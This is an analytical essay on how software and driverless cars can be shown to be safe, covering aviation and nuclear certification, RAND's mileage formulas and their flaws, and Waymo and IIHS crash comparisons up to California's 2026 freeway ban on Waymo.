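Aviation authorities certify software largely by how its developers produced and checked it. For many years they relied on the guidance in DO-178B, which called for more rigorous work where a failure would be more serious. Its successor, DO-178C, keeps this approach and rejects statistical estimates of software failure rates, as Daniels and Tudor point out. So in practice, the one-in-a-billion requirement does not cover software faults.

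According to Zhao, John Rushby argued that this process makes most sense as a way of gathering evidence that software may be perfect. Littlewood and Strigini agree that practices for avoiding and removing bugs are evidence of perfection rather than of any particular failure rate above zero. This makes the aviation approach more coherent than it first appears. However, it gives the regulator no estimate of how probable perfection is, and defect counts suggest that perfection is improbable for a large program.

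Leaving software out of risk calculations can also misdirect safety work. In an example from Ashmore, a system fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and the backup one of 10⁻². Analysts sometimes enter an absurdly low rate for software, such as 10⁻³¹. C then seems to account for practically all the risk, so engineers would spend their effort on it. But if the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the program and its backup together contribute 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as C.

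IEC 61508, an international standard that many other industries use, accepts statistical methods and also recommends sets of development practices for different bands of failure rates. Bishop and colleagues object that it does not specify how confident anyone should be that a system built in the recommended way falls within the band. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that in 2011 the standard's users still could not agree on what they were entitled to claim after following its practices.

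British nuclear regulators use numerical failure rates, but they do not rely on testing alone to support them. They accepted the figure of one in 1,000 for Sizewell B's software because of its production process and extensive analysis of the code. The long series of simulated emergencies came only after they had licensed the reactor, and its results supported the figure. Later tests can rarely check a judgement about process in this way, and the claim here was a modest one. The regulators' principles also call for people independent of the supplier to check the finished software and the tests. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Bishop, 2020) confirms that the British nuclear industry uses statistical testing for safety-critical systems.

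After Sizewell, members of a government study group proposed adding to the British legal requirement that risks be as low as reasonably practicable. Under their rule, assessors should also be "as confident as reasonably practicable" that a system meets its target. Regulators had not adopted the rule by the time Bishop and colleagues wrote. It would at least have required assessors to state their confidence, which nobody did clearly at Sizewell.

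### Whether to use numbers at all

Some engineers reject probabilities for design faults altogether. Littlewood and Strigini describe colleagues they respect who consider such figures impossible to justify, a waste of resources and a temptation to self-deception. Daniels and Tudor defend a similar view with the examples of a counter that overflows and a program that fails on 29 February. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples cannot show that the statistical model is flawed, because they break its conditions. The model requires independent trials with a constant chance of failure. Ladkin is right about the mathematics, but Daniels and Tudor's practical worry remains, because an engineer may not know that a program contains such a counter.

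Others defend the aviation approach by its record. Ashmore argues that the large amount of safety-critical software in use shows that approaches based on good practice work. Zhao cites Airbus's A320 family, which had made about 80 million flights by 2013, apparently without a critical failure of its flight control systems. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate below about 4 in 100 million flights. If a flight lasts two hours, that upper limit is still about 20 times the permitted rate, and the flights used different versions of the software. Regulators had none of this evidence when they first had to decide whether the aircraft could carry passengers.

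The record also does not show which practices were responsible. Pilots, backup systems and cautious design all help prevent accidents, and there is no comparable fleet whose developers ignored the guidance. Littlewood and Strigini complain that there is little hard evidence that the recommended practices improve the chances of success.

Some defenders of DO-178B have used Littlewood and Strigini's argument to claim that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, regulators are right to certify software without demonstrating it. Littlewood and Strigini reject this conclusion. They had summarized DO-178B as demanding a very low failure probability, acknowledging that nobody can prove it, and then accepting some other, insufficient method. Some readers called this summary a caricature.

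Their main reply is that critics of numbers cannot avoid probabilities either. Anyone who prefers one set of practices to another must believe that it makes accidents less frequent, which is a claim about probability. If the calculation shows little reason for confidence in a system before its first flight, they count that as a benefit of the method, because regulators and the public ought to know. This seems right to me for the decision to deploy, but it does not oblige anyone to invent a number that the evidence cannot support.

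Littlewood and Strigini deny having set any fixed numerical limit and call it absurd to apply the same one to all software. A nuclear protection system may consist of a few lines of code with no operating system, while air traffic control depends on huge networks of interacting programs. What an assessor can claim depends on the system, the evidence about it and what engineers have learned from similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing systems from the start to be easy to test and prove correct. The National Research Council likewise advises developers to limit what a system does if they cannot otherwise make it dependable enough at a reasonable cost.

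In 2005, Ladkin advised giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini describe three options for regulators, who can refuse to allow a system into service, allow it with limited confidence that it meets its target, or set a less strict target for its early years of operation. Under the last option, how much risk to accept while the evidence accumulates is a social and political decision.

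## How many miles it would take to prove a driverless car safer

Driverless cars face a less strict standard than flight controls, because people compare them with human drivers. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, or about one per 92 million. At 25 miles an hour, that is one death in 3.7 million hours of driving, about 270 times the failure rate that aviation allows for a critical system. Deaths are still rare enough to make testing very slow. In *Driving to Safety*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving it would take. Their figures are now the standard ones on the subject, though people often quote them without their conditions.

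### Three questions, three formulas

Suppose a company's cars have not killed anyone, and it wants to show that their death rate is no higher than the human rate H. Kalra and Paddock use the exact form of the rule of three, where C is the confidence level:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − H)

With 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock imagine a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. The fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year, so it would need 12.5 years to drive that far. They knew of no fleet that large at the time. Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves.

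Since real cars will sometimes kill people, Kalra and Paddock also ask how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within a proportion δ. A count of x deaths has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96√x, so the relative error falls only with the square root of the count. If the cars' true death rate is λ, the distance is

n = (1.96/δ)² / λ

For a margin of 20%, the numerator is 96 deaths. Driverless cars that kill as often as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to cause that many, which would take 400 years.

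What policymakers most want to know is whether the cars are safer than people. The distance needed to show this depends on how much safer they really are. If their death rate is lower by a proportion A, then

n = (1 − A)H × [(z₁ + z₂) / (AH)]²

Here z₁ is 1.645, which gives a car no safer than human drivers at most a 5% chance of passing the test. z₂ sets the statistical power, the chance that a car with the assumed improvement will pass. For a car 20% safer, 5 billion miles gives a power of 50%. Raising the power to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Over that distance, human drivers would kill about 124 people and the safer cars about 99.

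Kalra and Paddock repeat the calculations for reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, and reported crashes, at 190.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show a rate no worse than human, with no events at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
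| Show that a car 20% safer is safer, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

### Rarity and the size of the difference

The formula for comparing cars with people is easier to understand if we multiply both sides by H:

n × H = (1 − A)(z₁ + z₂)² / A²

The left side is the number of deaths that human drivers would cause over the length of the test. The right side doesn't contain a death rate, so the number of events the test needs depends on the size of the improvement and not on how rare the events are. Rarer events do take longer to collect. Reported crashes are about 174 times as common as deaths, so a test that counts crashes is about 1/174 as long.

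Because A is squared, smaller improvements take far more miles to detect. If the cars were 5% safer instead of 20%, the test would take 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". The confidence level matters much less. Based on the multipliers in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021), a death-free test needs only about three times as many miles for 99.99% confidence as for 95%.

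The number of years depends on the assumed fleet size. Ten thousand cars would cover 275 million miles in 46 days and 11 billion in about five years, and companies have since built fleets much larger than 100 cars. A large fleet also makes it easier to finish a test before the software changes. In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) objects that every update, perhaps every week, may invalidate the earlier miles. Kalra and Paddock, however, asked what a company could show before selling its cars to the public, when its fleet would normally be small.

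A regulator could shorten the test by requiring evidence only that the cars are not much worse than human drivers, an option Kalra and Paddock mention. If the regulator would tolerate a death rate up to 20% above the human one, and the cars were actually 20% safer, their formula gives about 2.8 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

### What 275 million miles would prove

The figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies in those miles. *Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a safety architecture, omits this condition when it cites the figure as the distance needed for 95% confidence that driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Some people even take it as the distance needed to prove a car 20% safer.

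A car that really was 20% safer would probably fail such a test. It would cause 2.4 deaths on average in 275 million miles, with only a 9% chance of causing none. If it passed, the company could claim a death rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles. To claim that the car was at least 20% safer, meaning a rate no higher than 0.87, the company would need 344 million miles without a death.

The 11 billion miles would not prove a 20% improvement either, although Kalra and Paddock's summary table suggests that they would. The hypothesis being tested is that the cars are no safer than people, so passing the test would show only that they are safer by some amount. Kalra and Paddock assume the 20% improvement in order to work out how long the test should be. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) make a similar mistake in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* when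 they treat the 5 billion miles as support for a rate of 0.87.

### Cars that are much safer

For a car 90% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives only 70 million miles as the test distance needed to prove this. That can't be right, because cars no safer than human drivers would have a 47% chance of driving that far without killing anyone, so a record of no deaths would prove very little.

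The formula fails because it treats the number of deaths as normally distributed. Kalra and Paddock say this is reasonable if more than 30 deaths are expected, which for a test with 80% power means improvements of up to about 31%. But they apply the formula to improvements of up to 90%, where the cars would cause fewer than 0.1 deaths on average during the test. The formula calculates its margin of error from the number of deaths observed, so if there are none, the margin is zero and the cars would pass after a single mile. If there is one death, the formula requires 243 million miles, which is fewer than the exact method requires when there are no deaths.

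Under exact Poisson limits, proving a driverless car safer takes 275 million miles with no deaths or 435 million with at most one. A car that is 90% safer has a 74% chance of passing the shorter test and a 92% chance of passing the longer one, so a company that wants at least an 80% chance of passing (80% power) needs the longer test. The table compares the formula with the shortest exact test for several levels of safety improvement.

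| True improvement | Kalra and Paddock's formula | Exact Poisson test | Deaths the safer cars would cause over the formula's distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 215 billion miles | 222 billion miles | 2,230 |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 12.9 billion | 99 |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 6 |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million | 0.4 |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million | 0.08 |

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, criticises RAND, Volvo and the driving-system developer Mobileye for using the normal distribution when there are so few deaths. Young instead calculates exact limits on the ratio of the driverless cars' fatal crash rate to that of human drivers, for records with up to ten fatal crashes. By this method, the required distance is only in the millions of miles for California, the United States and China, but 1.9 billion miles for Sweden, where human drivers already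 have very few fatal crashes.

Young is right about the approximation, but correcting it makes the tests longer, as the table shows. So the drop from billions to millions must come mainly from assuming much safer cars. Young's target is "Vision Zero", the goal of practically no road deaths, whereas RAND's billions are the miles needed to test a car only 20% safer than human drivers. "Millions" can also mean hundreds of millions. If we take the human rate as exactly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, Young's type of limit requires about 211 million miles without a death.

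The criticism doesn't apply to Mobileye's estimate of 30 billion miles, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) derive without a normal distribution in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They put the human rate at one death per million hours of driving and argue that society will demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines, or one death per billion hours. At 30 miles an hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. But by the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take 90 billion miles without a death. Their human rate is also about three times RAND's, and showing a thousandfold improvement on RAND's rate would take 275 billion miles.

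Young reports that Volvo estimated it would take 5 billion miles to show a 50% improvement. That is several times what either method in the table gives at the American death rate, perhaps because Swedish roads are much safer. These estimates differ mostly because they assume different improvements and different rates for human drivers.

### Starting with confidence in the car

None of these calculations takes into account what a company knew before the test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin defends the RAND study against the charge that it is dated, and expects that a Bayesian version, which would include such knowledge, would give similar results. Zhao and colleagues had already done a Bayesian analysis using conservative Bayesian inference, a worst-case method. Before the test, their assessor states only a degree of confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers.

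An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a driverless car is at least as safe as human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident. One who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million. The first assessor needs fewer miles because most of the confidence was there before the test began. Going from 90% to 95% only about doubles the odds, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this initial confidence could come from a simple, verified safety system that stops the car when the main software fails, but they call the general problem of justifying such strong beliefs unsolved.

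One death would raise the confident assessor's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, by the same formula. The worst case is now that a car meeting the goal would almost never kill anyone. A death is then strong evidence that this car does not meet it. So Ladkin is broadly right, unless the assessor has a strong prior and nobody dies.

### Which human rate to use

Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as a known number, and point out that this makes their results optimistic. If it comes from m miles of human driving, the standard formula for comparing two rates is

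(z₁ + z₂)² × [(1 − A)H/n + H/m] = (AH)²

Detecting a 20% improvement takes about 11 billion driverless miles if the human rate is known exactly. If that rate has to be estimated from an equal amount of human driving, the test takes about 25.5 billion miles of each. National statistics avoid most of this increase because Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year. With that much data, uncertainty about the human rate adds only about half a percent to the driverless miles needed.

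But the national average may be the wrong comparison. It includes motorcycles, which have about 20 times the overall death rate, and drunk drivers, who are involved in 41% of fatal crashes. Without the drunk-driving crashes, and assuming drunk drivers account for very few miles, the human rate falls to roughly 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. A car 20% safer than the average would then kill about a third more people per mile than sober drivers do. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, adds that new cars are much safer than the average car on the road, which is about 12 years old. Part of a new driverless car's advantage may therefore come from its airbags and brakes.

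A human benchmark that matches driverless cars more closely draws on fewer miles of driving. If it covers fewer than about 14 billion miles, the human rate is too uncertain for any amount of driverless driving to give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement. A benchmark limited to new cars with sober drivers in one city could easily fall short of that. Koopman also warns that companies have an incentive to pick whichever benchmark makes their cars look best.

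The human rate also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and they expected better vehicles might lower it further. Instead, it rose to 1.38 in 2021 before returning to about 1.10 in 2025, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. A car that matched human drivers in 2014, when the rate was 1.08, would have been 22% safer than human drivers in 2021 without improving, which is a larger difference than RAND's 11-billion-mile test was meant to detect.

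The latest figure, from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half of 2026* (2026), is 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, although the rate is usually lower in the first half of the year than in the second. The rate varies even more by location. In the first quarter of 2026, it was an estimated 1.55 in Arizona and 0.47 in Minnesota. A test against these rates would require 193 million miles without a death in Arizona and 637 million in Minnesota. The fairest comparison is with people driving in the same places during the same period, although that leaves less human data.

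### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a mailing-list discussion of the RAND study, suggests judging driverless cars by their crashes, because seat belts and airbags, which these cars will still have, stop many crashes from becoming fatal. Bishop estimates from RAND's graph that this would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each. But this again assumes no crashes in those miles. Human drivers have about two reported crashes per million miles, so a driverless car would have to be much better than they are to have a good chance of passing.

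Minor crashes are also hard to count in the same way for people and machines, so whether Google's cars seemed better or much worse than people depended on which crashes were counted. The cars had 11 crashes in their first 1.3 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock note that seven of them were too minor to require a report to the state. All 11 give a rate of about 850 per 100 million miles, more than four times the human rate of 190 reported crashes. The four more serious ones give about 310, which is above 190 but below the 382 that Kalra and Paddock estimate for people when unreported crashes are included.

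The problem persisted when federal reporting began in 2021. For the first four years, companies had to report any physical contact. Yet *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites research showing that people did not report more than half of US crashes in 2019 to the police, or about a third of those with injuries. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' reports and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have called the police for only 22% of the crashes. Researchers can reduce the problem by counting only crashes that set off an airbag or caused a serious injury, but that leaves them with far fewer crashes to study.

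Near misses are even more frequent. California has required companies to report disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues analysed 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's tests and estimated a median distance of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next one. Fewer disengagements could mean that the software has improved or that drivers trust the car too much to step in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that near misses probably do not predict accidents in the rare, difficult cases.

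To get from crashes to deaths, an assessor has to use

deaths per mile = crashes per mile × deaths per crash

Human drivers cause about one death per 174 reported crashes. If driverless cars had the same ratio, 80% fewer crashes would mean 80% fewer deaths. But if their crashes were five times as deadly, the death rate would not improve. Bishop's point about seat belts and airbags is a reason to expect a similar ratio when the crashes are similar, but it does not apply to a rare fault that makes a car drive into a pedestrian at full speed.

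Driverless cars' crashes are not very similar to human drivers'. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, finds that single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers', 19% to 56% as large depending on the definitions. For turns across another vehicle's path, the range is 23% to 46%. Among crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers'. Part of this gap arises because about half of the driverless cars were empty and had nobody inside to injure. Counting only those with passengers removes about 42% of the gap. The share of driverless cars' crashes that injure someone may therefore rise as more of the cars carry passengers.

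Measuring deaths per crash directly would not save any miles. If driverless cars crashed as often as people, 523 crashes without a death would show with 95% confidence that their crashes were no deadlier than people's, but the cars would have to drive 275 million miles to have that many. If they crashed half as often, each crash could be twice as deadly without raising the death rate, so 262 crashes without a death would be enough, but these would also take 275 million miles. Counting injuries instead of crashes leaves less to infer, since there is about one death for every 71 reported injuries, but an assessor still has to argue that driverless cars' injuries are no more likely to be fatal. A company can show fairly soon that its cars crash less often than people do, but to claim fewer deaths without driving hundreds of millions of miles, it has to explain why the remaining crashes should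 be no deadlier than people's.

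## What the record of driverless cars now shows

By the end of June 2026, cars from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. That is almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a test without deaths. People died in crashes with these cars during those miles, so Waymo cannot pass that test. But its cars have had so few crashes of other kinds that there is now strong evidence of a large improvement over human drivers, at least on the streets where they operate.

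### Waymo's own count

On its safety data hub, Waymo compares its cars' crashes in five areas with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its published differences and percentages imply these totals:

| Type of crash, to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
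| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Three serious crashes are too few to estimate the reduction precisely. If the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%.

Waymo takes human drivers' crashes from police records and their mileage from state traffic data for the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Dense districts have more crashes, so it weights the human crash rate toward the districts where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with the national number of crashes per mile would make the fleet's rate look nearly 80% too high.

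Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the about 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this adjustment, the calculated reduction in injury crashes for its cars would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious crashes or crashes in which airbags deploy.

The average human driver is still a fairly easy standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) mentions an estimate that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at two-thirds of the average rate. If that estimate is right, Waymo's cars have about 73% fewer injury crashes than such drivers. The age of the cars seems to matter less. In an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general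 and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

Another objection is that an empty car has no occupants to injure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply for injuries in general, but there is no similar check for serious injuries.

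### The Insurance Institute's count

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reduced 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024 to 977 separate incidents. They then removed incidents that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or happened while a person was driving, which left 736. All three researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cars' expensive sensors and the company names on their sides.

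Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard, including doubtful cases, in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in the same cities and years, again excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The result depends on the authors' judgement about which crashes to count, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse it. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, of which the authors dismissed 308 under their standard and counted 64. About 200 would have matched the human rate, so more than 40% of those dismissals would have to be wrong. Across all companies, the reports mention police involvement in only 16% of the crashes the authors dismissed.

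The two studies disagree more about individual cities.

| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's comparison to June 2026 | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS, 2021–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 3% more |
| Atlanta | 87% fewer | not included |

The Austin figure from IIHS is based on only two crashes and means very little. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about 5.3 times the human rate of 1.27 that IIHS found. The adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest may come from geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area while Waymo gave extra weight to the dense districts it serves. IIHS may also have missed some human crashes, because California's records often lacked coordinates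 and IIHS had to match place names instead.

This affects the overall result because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers. Applying the IIHS human injury rates to Waymo's mileage in the four cities that both studies cover gives a reduction of about 68% with Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes and 53% without it. So Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but 82% may be too high.

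All of this evidence concerns Waymo, the only company that publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location. They also complain of duplicate records and redacted descriptions, and they consider reading every description unsustainable as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously. The Chinese government releases no crash data, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, although the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go has announced more than 118 million driverless miles.

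### Deaths alone

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles to show a difference from human drivers. At least two fatal crashes have involved its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the others. Shaban of NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with no one in the driver's seat. Understanding AI reports that in September 2025 a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind while the car was pulling into a parking lot. The rider landed in the path of another car and died.

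Waymo's count of serious crashes, which includes fatal ones, stood at three in June 2026. Its comparison should therefore include two or three fatal crashes, unless Waymo was still waiting for the police report on another.

Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or once per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. RAND's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which would give only three, is the wrong one to use here. It counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, and it includes freeways, which had a much lower death rate than surface streets in 2023.

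If Waymo's cars had fatal crashes at the human rate, they would be expected to have had six, with a 6% chance of two or fewer and a 15% chance of three or fewer. Both chances are above the usual 5% threshold, so the record does not yet show that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The result is close, though, and depends on the benchmark. If human drivers would have had eight fatal crashes on Waymo's particular mix of streets, even three would be few enough to show a difference.

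Two fatal crashes are also more than we would expect if fatal crashes had fallen by 95%, as serious crashes in general have. The expected number would then be 0.3, with only a 4% chance of two or more. Two would not be surprising if fatal crashes had fallen by 80%.

Fatal crashes might fall less, and a plausible reason is that careful driving does less to prevent other vehicles from hitting the Waymo, which happened in both cases. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes with injuries or airbag deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, and in 72 of them another road user had run into the Waymo. The crash descriptions come from Waymo, so they should be treated with some caution. When Jang had a language model read such reports, it identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the contact data showed that it was. But in the more severe rear-end crashes,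 Jang's contact data show that driverless cars hit other vehicles only about an eighth as often as other vehicles hit them.

The types of crash that Waymo's cars avoid are better evidence about deaths than the total. Scanlon and colleagues found that fatal crashes more often involve a single vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, or vehicles travelling in opposite directions, and they warn that results for minor crashes may not carry over to fatal ones. Waymo's cars had 97% fewer single-vehicle injury crashes than expected and 93% fewer with pedestrians, which is a good reason to expect fewer deaths. They had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against an expected 13, a difference that could easily be chance.

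### What became of the 2016 estimate

Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take billions of miles to show that a car 20% safer than human drivers kills fewer people. Waymo's improvement is much larger, and its evidence comes mostly from injuries. To detect an 80% reduction in a given kind of crash, a fleet can drive the distance in which human drivers would have had 6.3 such crashes. It passes if it has had no more than two. A car that is 80% safer has an 87% chance of passing. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so the test would be short for most kinds of crash.

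| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Distance needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 1.7 million miles | 3 days |
| Airbag deployed | 1.61 | 3.9 million | 1 week |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 30 million | 7 weeks |
| Death | 0.022 | 286 million | 16 months |

With two fatal crashes, Waymo would have been only 15 million miles short of passing the last test in June 2026. But if a tester decides how many miles to require after seeing the number of fatal crashes, the cars have more than a 5% chance of passing by luck.

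This record does not help a company that has not started yet, because most of Waymo's miles came from carrying the public after release. In 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix, its cars covered 74,000 miles there without a human driver. At Waymo's benchmark rate for the city, human drivers would have had 0.14 injury crashes in that distance, so even a record with no injury crashes would have been very weak evidence of safety. Kalra and Paddock's argument still holds for the decision to let the cars carry passengers, which had to rest on supervised testing, simulation and engineering judgement.

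### Software that kept changing

Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software, even though a record built up by older versions may not hold for newer ones. Waymo defends this on the grounds that it wants to measure the effect of its whole service and that smaller samples would make the comparisons less certain.

Waymo's results have been steady. Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the 170 million miles to December 2025. In its next update, Waymo (2026) gave the same figure for the 220 million miles to March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Because these totals overlap, a recent rise in crashes might not show in them. Subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones leaves roughly 30 injury crashes in three months, where human drivers would have had about 160. The number of serious crashes did not rise,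 although human drivers would have had about eight more. That count may be slightly too low, since Waymo leaves a crash out of the serious category until it has the police report.

A bad update could still do some harm before anyone noticed. Suppose a new version doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes, from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and about an 80% chance of catching the change would take 14 million miles, or three and a half weeks. The new version would cause about 18 injury crashes in that time instead of 9. Its crash rate would still be 64% below Waymo's human benchmark, so a company with a large margin of safety can find such mistakes on the road and stay below the benchmark. An update that made only fatal crashes more common would take far longer to detect.

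### The move to freeways

Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven few miles on them. Its surface-street results are a poor guide to how its cars would do there. Its largest gain is at intersections, which freeways don't have. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, instead of an expected 404. The gain was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169. Excluding crashes at intersections and those involving pedestrians or cyclists, the overall reduction in injury crashes drops from 82% to about 68%, and applying even that figure to freeways assumes the cars cope equally well at freeway speeds.

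Understanding AI describes a crash in October 2025 that the comparison would have missed for another reason. A routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. About two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, and nothing touched this one. Police data on human drivers follow the same rule, so the comparison is fair unless driverless cars cause more crashes of this kind than human drivers do by stopping in unexpected places.

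On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Another incident involved Highway Patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a viral video, apparently of this incident, in which a Waymo tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had taken corrective steps, but its cars kept entering construction zones. In response to the new order, Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

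The ban is consistent with the good record on surface streets, because it concerns a different operational profile. It also shows that a crash rate per mile can reveal little about a rare situation. A car meets few freeway closures in a million miles, so it could mishandle many of them and still have a low crash rate. The probability of failure on demand, meaning the share of closures that a car wrongly enters, would measure this danger better. The three cars near Burlingame presumably ran the same software, so they were hardly independent trials.

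### Widening deployment in stages

Littlewood and Strigini offer the option of setting a less strict target for a system's early years, which implies starting small and expanding as evidence accumulates. Waymo has done roughly this, opening its service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. It checks new software against its own approval criteria before release. It also maintains a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable, and uses results from the road to test whether that process works.

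The rule of three shows why expanding in stages limits the harm. If a fleet has driven m miles without a certain kind of accident, then at the rule's upper limit for the accident rate, another m miles would bring three such accidents on average. So a company can keep the likely harm from an undiscovered danger small by no more than doubling its total mileage between reviews. It can still grow quickly, since going from 74,000 miles to 271.3 million takes only about 12 doublings.

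This reasoning fails if the new miles differ from the old ones, as they did on freeways. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) deals with the same difficulty for insurers, who have to price liability cover for cars entering new conditions. Credibility weighting, a standard insurance method, combines a small new record with older information and relies more on the new record as it grows. A company may also have to return to an earlier stage of testing. After the California order, Waymo said it would continue freeway testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

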